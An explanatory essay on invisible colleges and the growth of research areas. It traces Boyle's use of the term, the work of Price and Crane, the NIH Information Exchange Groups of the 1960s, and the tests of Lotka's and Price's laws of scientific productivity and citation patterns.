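# Invisible colleges and logistic growth models of research areas

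## What Price and Crane were trying to explain

An invisible college is an informal network of researchers who work at different institutions, keep in regular contact and share their results before publishing them. Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist turned historian of science, gave the term its modern meaning in 1963. Diana Crane, an American sociologist, built a theory around it in her book *Invisible Colleges* (1972). Both studied research areas, each made up of the researchers and papers devoted to one group of related problems. The study of oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells use oxygen to turn food into usable energy, is about the right size for a research area, while biochemistry is far too big.

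Research areas start small, and some then grow very fast until, sooner or later, the growth stops. Price and Crane suspected that a fairly small number of scientists who knew one another did much to make an area grow and to decide its direction. From the start, Crane also took seriously the alternative that scientists may simply read one another's papers, in which case an area can grow quickly without any of its members having met.

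### Boyle's college

The phrase "invisible college" is three centuries older than the theory. Robert Boyle, later one of the founders of modern chemistry, was nineteen when he used it in a letter of 22 October 1646 to Isaac Marcombes, his former tutor in Geneva. He mentioned the college again in letters to Francis Tallents, a Cambridge fellow, in February 1647 and to Samuel Hartlib in May 1647. Hartlib ran a huge correspondence network from London, passing on news of farming, schooling, chemistry and religion to Protestants across Europe. Historians have little other evidence about the college, and Boyle left no list of its members.

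In the familiar story, told for instance in MacTutor's online history *The Royal Society*, Boyle's college was a group of experimenters who began to meet around 1645 and became the Royal Society of London, with a royal charter in 1662. The story goes back to Thomas Birch, who edited Boyle's works in 1744. Birch identified the college with the physicians and mathematicians who were meeting in London at the time of the letters, partly at Gresham College, a foundation that offered public lectures. Some historians began to reject this identification in the 1940s, but others still followed Birch in the 1960s (Webster 1974, *New Light on the Invisible College*).

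Historians had reason to doubt that the London circle was Boyle's invisible college. Boyle joined the circle's successors only in the 1650s, after several of its members had moved to Oxford. Much of what historians know about the London meetings comes from the mathematician John Wallis, who wrote more than thirty years later, during a quarrel with another fellow of the Royal Society. Most scholars now look for the college nearer to Hartlib. Margery Purver argued in 1967 that it consisted of the people lobbying Parliament for Hartlib's "Office of Address", a public bureau for exchanging information, and Hartlib's friends did often call this office a college. But Webster points out that John Dury, Hartlib's closest ally, wrote a long series of letters about the office in 1646 and 1647 without mentioning experimental science, which was what excited Boyle. Webster instead proposes a smaller group,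 overlapping with Hartlib's, whose leading figure was Benjamin Worsley, a surgeon with a scheme for making saltpetre.

If the college was somewhere among Hartlib's friends, its link to the Royal Society is weak. Apart from Boyle, only William Petty, the physician and pioneer of economic statistics, later played a leading part there. This did not matter to the sociologists, who only wanted the name. Webster conceded that people already used it "almost indiscriminately" for any informal group of scientists and would continue to, whatever historians found.

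### Price and the piles of journals

Price (1922–83) was a tailor's son from London who took a doctorate in physics in 1946 and then went to Singapore to teach applied mathematics. In their memoir *Derek J. de S. Price (1922-83)*, his students Yagi, Badash and Beaver (1996) describe how he took custody of the university's complete run of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* and began to read it through. He stacked the volumes in order of date and noticed that the piles grew exponentially, meaning by a constant percentage, so that they always took the same time to double. This is the founding anecdote of scientometrics, the measurement of science by counting its people, papers and references.

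Almost nobody cared when Price announced this at a congress in 1950. He took a second doctorate, in history, at Cambridge, and became an expert on old scientific instruments, especially the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator. In 1959 he came to Yale, where he was soon running a new department of the history of science and medicine. He kept counting, and found that the number of scientists, journals and articles mostly doubled every ten to fifteen years. Eri Yagi, then a physics student in Tokyo, applied his method to Japanese doctorates in science from 1898 to 1957 and to the membership of Japan's main physics and mathematics society, and found nearly the same doubling time.

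Price's best-known remark, that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now, follows from this. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a scientist's career lasts 45, the number doubles three times during one career. Of every eight people who ever became scientists, only one did so more than 45 years ago, and the other seven, or 87.5 per cent, are still alive. The proportion is the same at any date as long as growth is steady, so the remark would have been as true in 1700 as in the twentieth century.

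Steady growth cannot go on forever, though. Price often pointed out that if it did, the whole American budget would soon go to science and every human being would be a scientist. He concluded that the curve had to bend into an S shape. He applied this idea to science as a whole, and others later applied it to single research areas. He made the case in lectures at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1962 and published them the next year as *Little Science, Big Science*.

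In his third lecture, "Invisible Colleges and the Affluent Scientific Commuter", Price turned from the size of science to the people in it. He argued that when a field has too many workers for anyone to keep up with, its leading members form smaller groups and stay in touch by travelling to one another's institutions and conferences. The preface to the 1986 edition is by the sociologist Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, an early database of references between papers. In *Foreword to Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, they credit Price with reviving Boyle's term "invisible college" and widening its meaning to a group no larger than personal relationships can manage.

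Merton and Garfield remark that Price spoke of "laws" where others would have spoken of hypotheses. Lawrence Badash, who studied under Price and later graded exams for his lecture course, found that he got the gist right but that some of his supporting facts did not match the textbooks. Several "laws" in the theory of invisible colleges likewise began as bold guesses that other people checked.

### Crane, Kuhn and the sociologists

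Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* came out in 1962, a year before Price's book. Kuhn, another physicist who had moved into history, argued that scientists spend long periods working within a shared framework, or paradigm, from which they learn what counts as a good problem. Failures accumulate, and eventually a new framework replaces the old one. Both men treated the scientific community as the thing that grows and changes, although Price's curves don't describe ideas and Kuhn's account has almost no numbers.

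Crane was one of the first to see this as a subject for sociologists. She took her doctorate at Columbia and taught at Yale, Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) recalled that few American sociologists in the late 1960s were interested in science, and that Merton had done important early work but was no longer active in the field. This was a little harsh, since his paper on how scientists who are already famous collect most of the credit appeared in *Science* in January 1968. The push to study science came from outside sociology, from Kuhn and above all from Price, who held a conference in his office at Yale for a few young researchers, including Crane, Susan Crawford, Nicholas Mullins and Gerald Zaltman.

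Price and Crane wanted to know whether scientists in a research area talked to each other about their research and formed groups in any serious sense. Price had worked mostly from publications, which cannot settle the question. Crane surveyed the researchers in an area about their contacts with one another. She drew on two strands of sociology to interpret their answers. Students of the diffusion of innovations had traced how a new practice passes from person to person through a community. Charles Kadushin had described "social circles", loose groups whose members are connected, often through third parties, without formal membership or a leader.

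Crane acknowledged how far her model went beyond her evidence. She called it "highly speculative" and an attempt to guess at the most general features of scientific growth, because the data were very limited. The model described change over time, but each of the studies behind it had looked at a research area at a single moment. She also said that the studies dealt much more with how scientists communicate than with what they communicate. In 1989 she thought that later research had mostly supported her, and Merton and Garfield had said much the same about the early studies in 1986. These were sympathetic judges, as Crane was assessing her own book and Price had promoted Garfield's citation index from its earliest years.

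### The theory in five steps

Stripped of detail, the theory that grew out of Price's and Crane's work is this:

1. Someone publishes a striking idea or result, and it attracts researchers who had been working on other things.
2. A few of these people write much more than the rest and get to know one another. They become the core of the area.
3. The core trains students, finds collaborators and passes new results around early, and in this way influences which problems everyone else takes up.
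4. Each recruit writes papers and helps to attract further recruits, so the literature grows by a roughly constant percentage a year.
5. The good problems run out, or the members fall out over how to go on. Fewer people join, growth slows, and in the end it stops.

Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* credits Crane in particular with the idea that invisible colleges grow and fade with the state of the central problem that holds them together.

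Anyone with a good library can check whether a literature grew quickly and then levelled off, but it is much harder to show that a core of people who knew one another made it grow. The curve would look the same if a new instrument or a generous funder drew scientists into an area and each of them worked from the journals alone. An area could also boom for some other reason, and its most productive authors could then meet at the conferences that follow. A sociologist who arrived ten years later would find a tight core and might mistake it for the cause. A survey at a single moment cannot rule this out, which is why Crane's admission about her data matters so much.

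Price and Yagi came closer to observing recruitment directly. In 1962 they sorted the physicists active in Japan between 1870 and 1930 into three generations: foreign teachers together with the first Japanese to train abroad, the Japanese students of that group, and the students of Japanese teachers. The number of physicists in the last generation, whom they called home-grown, increased exponentially, as one would expect if students go on to teach students of their own. But a national profession is much broader than a research area, and professors have an influence over their students that the core members of an invisible college, scattered over many universities, do not have over their colleagues.

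### Papers, citations and co-authors

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of record. The simplest is a count of papers per year. Counting is easy once someone has decided which papers belong to the area, but that decision can change the curve. A bibliography that misses the early papers, for example, makes growth look more sudden than it was. Counts also don't always produce the smooth lines Price is famous for. In 1961, for the American Chemical Society, he had Badash count the contents of *Chemical Abstracts*, a journal that summarizes the world's chemical papers. Badash spent weeks on this in the Yale library, and most of his plots showed no pattern.

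A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one. Price borrowed a technique from the study of small groups, in which he recorded a 1 for each pair of papers if the later cited the earlier and a 0 if it did not. Donald Beaver, another student, did this for the several hundred papers on N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that French physicists mistakenly reported in 1903. He put the papers in order of date and marked each citation with a cross on a large sheet. Price held the sheet flat at eye level, squinted along the diagonal, and said he could see the research front, the recent papers on which new work mostly builds. The grid became part of his paper "Networks of Scientific Papers" (1965). The N-ray papers had enough structure to help Price find the research front even though their subject did not exist, so an orderly pattern of citations is not evidence that the science is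 sound. It also doesn't prove that the scientists knew each other, because a scientist can cite a stranger or someone long dead.

Co-authorship is better evidence of contact, since people who write a paper together have nearly always dealt with each other. It was also becoming more common. The only smooth curve Badash found was for the share of chemical papers with a single author, which fell from about 80 per cent early in the century to about 55 per cent in 1950 and about 35 per cent in 1960. But co-authorship misses friends who talk every week and never publish together, and analysts must decide whether to credit each of four authors with a whole paper or a quarter of one.

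Price and Beaver combined these records in their 1966 study, "Collaboration in an Invisible College". The US National Institutes of Health had set up groups whose members sent in papers before publication and received copies of everyone else's. Price joined the group on oxidative phosphorylation, rather proud that he did not understand the subject and could therefore be objective about it. Beaver put every paper on an index card with its authors and references, and the two men sorted the cards. They noticed two large clusters of co-authors forming, and the members of each rarely cited papers from the other. Price already believed that no subfield holds together beyond 300 to 500 people, and he predicted that this one would split. According to Yagi and colleagues, he came back from a conference a year or two later delighted to have learned that he was right. The clusters were the followers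 of two strong personalities who were fighting over how research in the area should proceed, a quarrel the cards had not shown. This is one successful prediction, reported in a memoir that people fond of Price wrote thirty years later.

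## How an invisible college works

Price's account of the invisible college starts from how much a scientist can read. If a scientist follows 100 colleagues who each write three papers a year, that is about six papers a week, which a diligent person can read alongside their own research. With 1,000 colleagues it would be nearly sixty a week, and nobody could keep up. These rates are only an illustration, but Price believed that about 100 colleagues was the most anyone could manage, and that scientists had been running into this limit for centuries.

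Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, a review of the research that followed Price and Crane, quotes Price's short history of scientific societies. When a country had only a hundred or so scientists, they could all belong to one body, such as the Royal Society in London or the American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia. Later they could split into specialist societies of about the same size. By the 1960s even the smallest branches of science were too large for a society of that size. Splitting them further did not help much, because scientists also have to follow neighboring fields. After physics and chemistry separated, physical chemistry and chemical physics grew up between them, and physicists and chemists had to follow those too.

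According to Price, the leading researchers chose their own group of a hundred colleagues who worked on the same problems, wherever they were employed, and relied on them for news instead of trying to read everything.

Citations give some support for the figure of 100. Price (1965) reported that papers at the research front fall into clumps, with many citations inside each clump and few between clumps. A typical clump was the work of about 100 authors, "give or take a factor of two", or 50 to 200. He said that such a cluster of authors could often be identified with an invisible college. In a radio talk, one of *The Chicago lectures*, he described the clumps without that qualification as invisible colleges whose members lived by "taking in each other's washing". This evidence is weaker than it first seems, because Price already had the number by 1963, before he had the clumps, and a range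 as wide as 50 to 200 is easy to match.

### Preprints, visits and summer schools

Members of a college kept in touch by post and by travel, according to a passage from Price's 1962 lecture reproduced by Quality Research International. They sent each other reprints of published papers, preprints of papers not yet published, and what Price called "pre-preprints", which reported work in progress and results the sender expected to have soon. A member could therefore learn about a result before there was a paper to read.

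Members also met by visiting one another. They became good at getting invitations to places where several of the others worked, stayed for a short time, moved on to the next place and eventually went home. Each group had its own circuit of universities, research centres and summer schools. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs, far too many for one conference to bring together usefully, but a circuit lets people meet a few at a time. Price thought that within a few years every important member of the group had worked with all the others. He also thought that members felt more loyalty to the group than to the university that paid them, unless that university was on the circuit.

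Price said that invisible colleges solved a communication crisis by reducing a large group to a small select one whose members could deal with each other in person. This helps only the members, because everyone else still has to read the whole literature and gets it later.

Price nevertheless wanted to encourage the colleges, because an invitation to join the circuit gave scientists standing without adding more papers. He believed that scientists had invented the scientific paper less to inform one another than to establish who owned a discovery. If so, many papers exist mainly to earn their authors credit, and he thought that publication earned less credit as more people published. But the people on the circuit were also generally the people who published most, so if invitations did replace papers as a source of standing, the effect was too weak to stop them publishing heavily. They might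 have published even more without the invitations, but nobody can check that.

### The feedback

In Price's account, the scientific elite had also won prestige with the public and above all with employers, which brought them enough money to travel. Scientists who travel meet more possible collaborators and hear about new results early. This helps them do work that others notice, which leads to more invitations, and the group becomes stronger as its members do. Price called this an automatic feedback mechanism and said that it increased the colleges' "strength and power within science".

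Price worried that people outside this loop would suffer, and that fields and countries where a commuting circuit had not yet developed were in danger of losing strength and efficiency. For example, a biochemist in a country that none of the leading groups visits reads about an important result when the journal arrives, many months after the members heard of it. By then they have done the obvious next experiments. Her own paper comes out late and attracts little notice, so nobody invites her, even if she is as able as the members. Price's remedy was to make commuting easier, which would help her only if someone opened the circuit to her.

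Each link in this chain is plausible, but visits and conversations leave few records, so the strength of each link is hard to measure. The mailed papers that Price and Beaver sorted for their 1966 study of oxidative phosphorylation were much easier to count.

### A congress by mail

In January 1961 Errett Albritton, an administrator at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), devised the scheme behind those papers, the Information Exchange Groups, with two biochemists, David Green and Philip Handler (Cobb, 2017, *The prehistory of biology preprints*). Members could send in papers, comments and technical notes, and the NIH copied each "memo" and mailed it to the whole group free of charge. Every memo's cover carried Albritton's slogan, "continuing international congress by mail". Readers were not supposed to cite a memo without permission, but its author could use it to prove they had made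 a discovery first.

Green chaired the first group, on oxidative phosphorylation and the closely related subject of terminal electron transport. The founders had wanted only "leading investigators", a plan close to Price's idea of a select college. They soon opened membership to anyone above the level of graduate student, although the chair of each group still decided who got in. The first group grew from 32 members to 386 within four years, doubling about every thirteen months, far faster than science as a whole. Most of the new members must have already been working on the subject, or near it, and now wanted the memos.

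By the end of 1965 there were several groups, with 3,663 members in 46 countries, and the NIH had sent out 2,561 different memos. About 80 per cent of these were articles, and the rest were technical notes and, occasionally, debates. Journals had already accepted about a third of the articles before the NIH sent them out, so a little more than half of all memos were preprints that no referee had approved.

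Some eminent scientists declined to take part. Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, told Albritton that there was already too much careless and rapid communication in his field. Yet Crick had spent much of the previous six years sending his own informal papers round a private network, the RNA Tie Club. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner declined in 1963, saying that existing informal contacts were enough. Both men were, in effect, already members of an invisible college. Scientists outside such networks had more to gain. More than a third of the groups' members worked outside the United States, and Green said that the memos kept researchers abroad, including some in communist countries, as well informed as their North American colleagues. If he was right, the memos reduced the danger that Price saw in the commuting circuit without requiring anyone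 to travel.

Crick later changed his mind, and by October 1965 he was proposing members for a new group on nucleic acids and the genetic code. His "wobble hypothesis", which explains how a single molecule can read several of the genetic code's three-letter words, was one of that group's most important memos. But he also warned Albritton that his laboratory could not cope with the number of copies it was receiving. More than 1,100 scientists signed up for the new group as soon as it opened in early 1966. An exchange that large recreates the flood of paper that a college of 100 is meant to prevent.

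### The core and the passers-by

Price and Beaver used the first group's memos to work out who wrote with whom. They found a small core of very active researchers who kept producing memos, and a much larger floating population whose members typically co-authored one or two memos with someone in the core and then did not appear again. The most prolific author also had the most collaborators. Price had guessed that the elite of any field is about the square root of its total size, which for 386 people would be about 20.

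The pattern fits the idea that an invisible college is a small circle inside a research area, not the area itself. In his radio lecture, Price offered a reason why so many names come and go. He estimated that about two of every three people who had ever reached the research front had left it for teaching, administration or industry. He also suggested that papers with many authors were partly a way for colleagues to communicate and partly a way to publish people who would otherwise have almost nothing in print. A student who helped with one experiment and then took a job at a drug company would look like one of the passers-by.

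Some of the passers-by may simply have been new members. When a group doubles every thirteen months, about half its members have joined in that time. Those who joined late had time for only a memo or two before Price and Beaver stopped counting, and some may have become very productive afterwards. Counting memos over a short period of rapid growth makes the core look smaller, and the other members more fleeting, than they would look over a whole career.

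"Collaboration in an Invisible College" is the sixth chapter of *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the 1986 edition of Price's book, but the acknowledgements did not mention that Beaver co-wrote it. Garfield (2005), who had co-written the book's foreword, corrected the omission in a note to a mailing list for scientometricians.

### An invisible college with a mailing list

The NIH's records made the first group easy to study, but the group was unusual. Members of an invisible college choose each other, whereas a chair admitted people to this group and an office sent them all the same memos, so two members could receive each other's work for four years without any direct contact. Even Price was a member, though he did not understand the biochemistry. The list had 386 names, almost four times the size of the largest group he thought anyone could handle, and it included both of the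 rival clusters that he and Beaver had noticed. Any real college was therefore smaller than the list, and there may well have been two.

The memos also recorded only part of the communication between scientists. Most were finished articles, so they leave out the phone calls, visits and pre-preprints, which may matter most in Price's account. The list also doesn't show who would have been in contact without it. Some of the collaborations must have been older than the group and others may have begun because of a memo, but the cards Beaver sorted don't show which were which.

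The case is better evidence that scientists valued early access to one another's work. In surveys that Cobb reports, 94 per cent of the members who replied said that reading a memo had improved a decision about their research, and 68 per cent thought that the memos had saved time and money. Satisfied members were probably more likely to reply, and one useful memo in several years was enough for a yes to the first question. Still, hundreds of busy people had taken the trouble to join. The most important memos were usually articles that later appeared in print, so the main benefit was seeing them sooner, by six months to a year in Green's estimate. Albritton had also hoped for more debate, but there is no evidence that debate increased.

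### Why the groups closed

The journals ended the scheme, though it was also becoming expensive. Each copy of a memo cost between 10 and 50 cents, and every member needed a copy of every memo. If a group doubled in size and its members kept writing at the same rate, it needed four times as many copies. The group on immunopathology, the study of diseases that involve the immune system, gained over 600 members and produced over 300 memos in little more than a year. That required up to 180,000 copies, which would cost between $18,000 and $90,000. By 1967 the NIH expected the whole programme to cost $400,000 a year.

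In April 1966 the American Association of Immunologists, which published its own journal, voted by 56 to 39 against publishing articles that had already circulated in the immunopathology group. Over the summer the editors of *Nature* attacked the groups as a waste of money and said that preprints lacked considered judgement. In September the editors of 13 biochemical journals met in Vienna and agreed to refuse any paper that had circulated as a memo. Few scientists would give up a journal article to circulate a memo. In November the editor of *Science*, Philip Abelson, suggested that the government was subsidizing "shoddy merchandise". The NIH announced that month that it would close the groups the following March, and *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Secret colleges end".

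Green thought that the editors' stated objections (duplication, copyright and the lack of review) hid a fear that their journals would lose prestige. The timing supports at least his account of what ended the groups, because the NIH gave up within two months of the Vienna meeting. The objection about review was still serious, and Price's theory barely addresses it. Quality Research International criticizes the theory more generally for treating a result as accepted knowledge once it has circulated within the college. Members of a small circle may be good judges of one another's work, but outside readers cannot tell whether anyone in the circle has checked it.

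Of the seven groups, only the one on interferon, a protein that helps cells resist viruses, carried on without the NIH, after 93 per cent of its roughly 250 members voted to do so. To save money, the group limited memos to eight pages and sent them out as reduced-size photographs, with the support of the American Institute of Biological Sciences. It was still doing so in the late 1970s. The other groups ended almost at once. Their members may have gone back to writing to colleagues they already knew, as Price would have expected, but no office kept a record of such letters.

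## How output concentrates in a small core

Price's guess that the elite of any field is about the square root of its size goes back to a count by the American statistician Alfred Lotka (1926). For *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Lotka counted the papers listed under each name in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916. He covered only names beginning with A and B, which gave him 6,891 chemists. He left out companies and credited each joint paper to its senior author alone. He also counted each person's contributions in Felix Auerbach's historical tables of physics, which list only important work, by 1,325 people, from the beginnings of the subject to 1900.

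The two sources have little in common, but the results were nearly the same:

| Papers or contributions | Chemists | Physicists | Inverse square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The last column is Lotka's law, under which the number of authors who write k papers is about 1/k² of the number who write one. For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. If c is the share of authors with a single paper, the shares for all values of k add up to c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), which is cπ²/6. This total must be 1, so c is 6/π², or about 61 per cent.

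On logarithmic scales, Lotka's law is a straight line with a slope of −2. Lotka measured 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists, and later writers have often let this exponent vary by field. A higher exponent means a larger share of authors with one paper and a smaller share with many.

### Price's law

Price's law is the claim that half of an area's papers come from a group of authors whose size is the square root of the area's total number of authors. In an area with 100 authors, 10 would write half the papers, and in one with 10,000 authors, 100 would.

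In 1976 Price derived this result in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, using a distribution very close to Lotka's. Suppose that an area has P authors and that a fraction 1/n of them write at least n papers. The most productive author then has about P papers, the next has P/2, the next P/3, and so on. The top r authors together have P(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/r) papers, which is roughly P log r, and all P authors together have roughly P log P. The top r authors therefore write half of the papers when log r is half of log P, which means r is the square root of P.

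The derivation requires the most productive author to write about as many papers as there are authors. For the chemists in *Chemical Abstracts*, that would be 6,891 papers in ten years, or almost two a day. The actual maximum was 346 papers, by the biochemist Emil Abderhalden, and Lotka remarked that even these were not the work of one person unassisted.

In an area with 1,000 authors, Price's elite would be 32 people. Under Lotka's law, 608 authors write one paper, 152 write two, and so on down to about one author with exactly 25 papers. Beyond 25, the law gives less than one author for each particular number of papers, but these fractions should add up to about 24 authors. If 608/k² authors write exactly k papers, about 608/k write k or more, so the most productive author should have about 600.

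*Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) gives the total output of the top r authors under Lotka's law as n₁ ln(1 + r·k_max/n₁), where n₁ is the number of authors with one paper and k_max is the output of the most productive author. If k_max is 25, the top 32 authors write about 510 of roughly 2,270 papers, or 22 per cent. If k_max is 600, they write about 2,120 of 4,190, or half. The numbers of authors with one, two or three papers hardly change between the two cases, so these counts fit Lotka's law in both, but Price's law holds only in the second. More generally, *An exact calculation of Price's law for the law of Lotka* (Egghe, 1987) proves that the top authors' share depends on the average number of papers per author, and that only some averages give Price's result.

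Lotka's own data look like the case with the low cut-off. His table covers 6,891 chemists, and the 83 most productive, the square root of that number, wrote about 18 per cent of the 22,939 papers. The top 600 or so, nearly 9 per cent of the chemists, wrote half. Among the physicists, the top 36 made about 22 per cent of the contributions.

Lotka's inverse square law predicts about 137 chemists with more than 30 papers, but the table has only 71. Lotka thought that he had found somewhat more very productive people than his law allows. The data look that way on a graph because a single chemist with 114 papers stands well above the line, while the many paper counts that no chemist reached have no marks.

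### How the laws did in tests

Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, reanalysed the same 6,891 chemists with modern statistics. He compared a pure power law with one that has an extra factor, which halves with every 40 or so additional papers and so makes very high outputs rarer. The version with the extra factor fitted far better, with a test statistic of 118 against a threshold of 6.6 for significance at the 1 per cent level. Smolinsky warned that in a sample this large even small departures from a law become significant, and the pure law did give an exponent of 1.97. Lotka's law therefore describes most authors well but the most productive few poorly. Lotka had left those few out when he fitted his line, and Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, criticized him for the omission.

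Results in other fields were mixed, partly because people tested the law badly. Larry Murphy reported in 1973 that it held for the first decade of *Technology and Culture*, a journal on the history of technology, and Alan Schorr soon reported the same for writers on map libraries. Coile (1978), in *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, found that both were wrong. Murphy had calculated his predictions from the actual number of authors with one article, so they had to match for that group, which contained most of the authors. Coile removed the co-authors, as Lotka had done, and found that 125 of the remaining 164 authors, or 76 per cent, had written one article. The law requires 61 per cent, and the difference was too large to be explained by chance. Schorr's data on 306 authors failed the same test.

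Radhakrishnan and Kernizan (1979), in *Lotka's Law and Computer Science Literature*, also found considerable deviations from the law. Nicholls (1989), in *Bibliometric modeling processes and the empirical validity of Lotka's Law*, concluded that most of the published tests could not settle whether the law holds, because their methods differed too much for the results to be compared.

Price's law has held up less well, partly because of a 1976 paper on how to interpret Lotka's law that Price wrote with Allison, Griffith, Moravcsik and Stewart. According to Rousseau (2002), in *Price and Rousseau*, this paper and Nicholls's 1988 study of the square root law both showed that Price's law is "too simple". Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out a probability distribution that obeys the law exactly and found no evidence that it describes how scientists publish.

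Output is unequal across science as a whole. tutor2u's *in praise of inequality in science*, a blog post, attributes nearly half of all papers to an elite 1 per cent of scientists. But among a million authors, Price's elite would be only 1,000 people, a tenth of that 1 per cent.

### Who gets the credit, and over how long

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count papers with several authors. Suppose a professor writes ten papers, each with a different student. If every author gets full credit, the professor has ten papers and each student has one. If only the senior author gets credit, the data show either one person with ten papers or ten people with one each, depending on whether the professor or the students are the senior authors. The same ten papers can therefore show extreme concentration or none. Lotka's rule of counting only the senior author made little difference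 in 1907, when most chemical papers had a single author, but it matters far more in fields where teams write nearly everything. In 1976 Price still saw no adequate theory of how to divide the credit.

The choice of period also affects how concentrated output appears. Lotka counted only ten years of each chemist's work, so someone who retired in 1908 or started in 1915 could easily appear with a single paper. *The Dependence of Lotka's Law on the Selection of Time Periods*, a study of mathematical logic from 1874 to 1990, reports that the distribution falls more steeply when the period cuts off many careers. The effect is stronger in a fast-growing area, where newcomers can look like people who contribute briefly and leave, as may have happened in Price and Beaver's count of memos.

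### Success breeds success

The most influential explanation for this concentration is cumulative advantage, in which people who already have papers, citations or standing gain more of them faster. Merton called it the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. Price kept only the idea that those who have receive more. He reasoned that not publishing is not a failure that others would notice, so it is not punished.

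His simplest model uses urns. Each author is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. A red draw is a success, and the ball goes back with another red one. A black draw ends the drawing from that urn. The chance of success is a half on the first draw, two-thirds on the second and three-quarters on the third. Of 1,000 urns, about 500 never succeed, 167 succeed once, 83 succeed twice, and about one should reach 1,000 successes. For large numbers of successes, the distribution approximates an inverse square law. The urns start out identical, so the huge differences at the end are due to luck, which the rules magnify.

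For citations Price used a population that grows. New papers keep arriving, and their references go to older papers in proportion to the citations those papers already have. He counted publication itself as a first citation, since otherwise a paper with none could never get started. The number of papers with n citations then falls roughly as 1/n^(m+2), where 1/m is the average number of citations per paper. This makes the model easy to test, because the average depends on how long a period a citation index covers:

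| Period of the index | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | about 6 | 5.3 |
| One year | about 3 | 3.2 |
| Five years | about 2.2 | 2.1 |

The one-year figure comes from nearly 1.9 million papers, and the other two come from hand counts of about 6,000 each. The result is impressive for a formula with one adjustable number, although the three-month prediction was noticeably off. Price thought the small sample might explain the error.

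Price applied the same formula to authors, for whom he had less data. With m at about 0.7, it predicts that 63 per cent of authors write only one paper and that the most productive of a million authors writes about 3,400. The highest total he knew of was 3,904, by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell. But the derivation of his square root law requires m to be zero. If m is 0.7, the top 32 of 1,000 authors write about 30 per cent of the papers, not the half that the law predicts, and if m is 1 they write about 24 per cent. Price's best estimate of m for authors is therefore evidence against his law.

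### Or some people are better at it

A rival explanation is that researchers differ from the start. Some have more talent, better laboratories or more time, and would write more papers even if nobody rewarded them for earlier ones. Smolinsky thinks Lotka's law probably comes from a process of this general kind, in which authors publish at random but at different rates and over careers of different lengths. The right mixture of rates and career lengths can produce the same curve as Price's urns. Lotka had already warned that the shape of such a curve throws "little or no light" on its cause.

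One way to separate the explanations is to follow researchers who started at the same time. If each researcher publishes at a fixed rate, luck evens out over time, so relative inequality within the group should fall towards a steady level. If each paper makes the next one more likely, early luck compounds and inequality should rise. Paul Allison and John Stewart reported in 1974 that output was more unequal among older scientists than among younger ones, which is consistent with cumulative advantage. But they compared people of different ages at a single point in time, so the older generation may have been more unequal all along.

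Differences in career length also matter. Price and his colleague Gürsey found that authors differ less in how fast they publish than in how long they keep publishing. Vitanov and Ausloos describe a model that combines differences in career length with cumulative advantage. An author's chance of writing another paper rises in proportion to the papers they already have, and authors leave the subject at random. If they leave at the same rate as each paper leads to another, the model produces an inverse square law. Without departures, the curve for authors who have been active for the same time falls off much faster than that.

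The study of mathematical logic fits this model, since Lotka's pattern disappeared when the study compared authors with the same number of active years. But this support is weaker than it looks, because if the study measured active years from publications, an author with one paper has only one active year, and grouping authors by active years partly groups them by output.

Price and Gürsey found that an author who published only briefly had about one chance in four of having that work cited, while the papers of the most productive regular authors nearly always drew citations every year. Price thought authors keep publishing because a good reception encourages them and helps them win promotion. But the figures would look the same if weaker researchers wrote papers that nobody needed and then left for other work.

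Price's model even needs differences in quality to get started. At the rate he estimated, each citation brings only 0.07 more per year, so a paper needs about 14 before it can expect one new citation a year. This is much too slow to explain Oliver Lowry's 1951 paper on measuring protein, which collected 29,655 citations between 1961 and 1972, nearly five times as many as any other paper. Price concluded that other scientists judge a paper around the time it appears, and that the first burst of citations usually determines how it is cited later. He took the size of this burst as a measure of quality. But he also noted that a paper can become known through informal communication before publication, and an author with good contacts could get a larger burst for the same work. Cumulative advantage can explain why an early lead lasts, but the lead may come from quality, luck or contacts.

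### A core without contact

A textbook by Egghe and Rousseau connects Price's law with invisible colleges, but paper counts can't show whether the most productive people in an area know one another. If 20 or 30 people write a large part of the papers, they probably do, but the urns have no contact with one another and some still end up with far more successes than the rest. Thirty professors who each run a large laboratory and have never exchanged a letter would look the same in a count of papers as thirty friends who meet every summer. Crane had to ask scientists about their contacts before she could say that the most productive ones in her areas linked the others together.

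Lotka's physicists are the clearest case of concentrated output without an invisible college. He took them from Auerbach's tables, which cover the history of physics up to 1900. Many of them died long before others were born, so they could not have formed one. Yet their output follows the inverse square law more closely than the output of his chemists, who were all working in the same ten years.

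## The research front and the age of citations

Citations are a better guide to contact between researchers than counts of papers, because each citation links a paper to earlier work that its author presumably knew. Price was especially interested in the age of the cited work. If the leading researchers in an area share new results quickly, their papers should heavily cite work that is only a year or two old.

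In "Networks of Scientific Papers" (1965), Price looked for this pattern in Garfield's citation index for 1961. He sorted that year's citations by the date of the paper cited. Among older papers, the number of citations halved with every 13.5 years further back. The literature had been doubling at about the same rate, so there were also about half as many papers to cite. Older papers therefore had about the same chance of being cited whatever their age, and they received about one citation a year on average.

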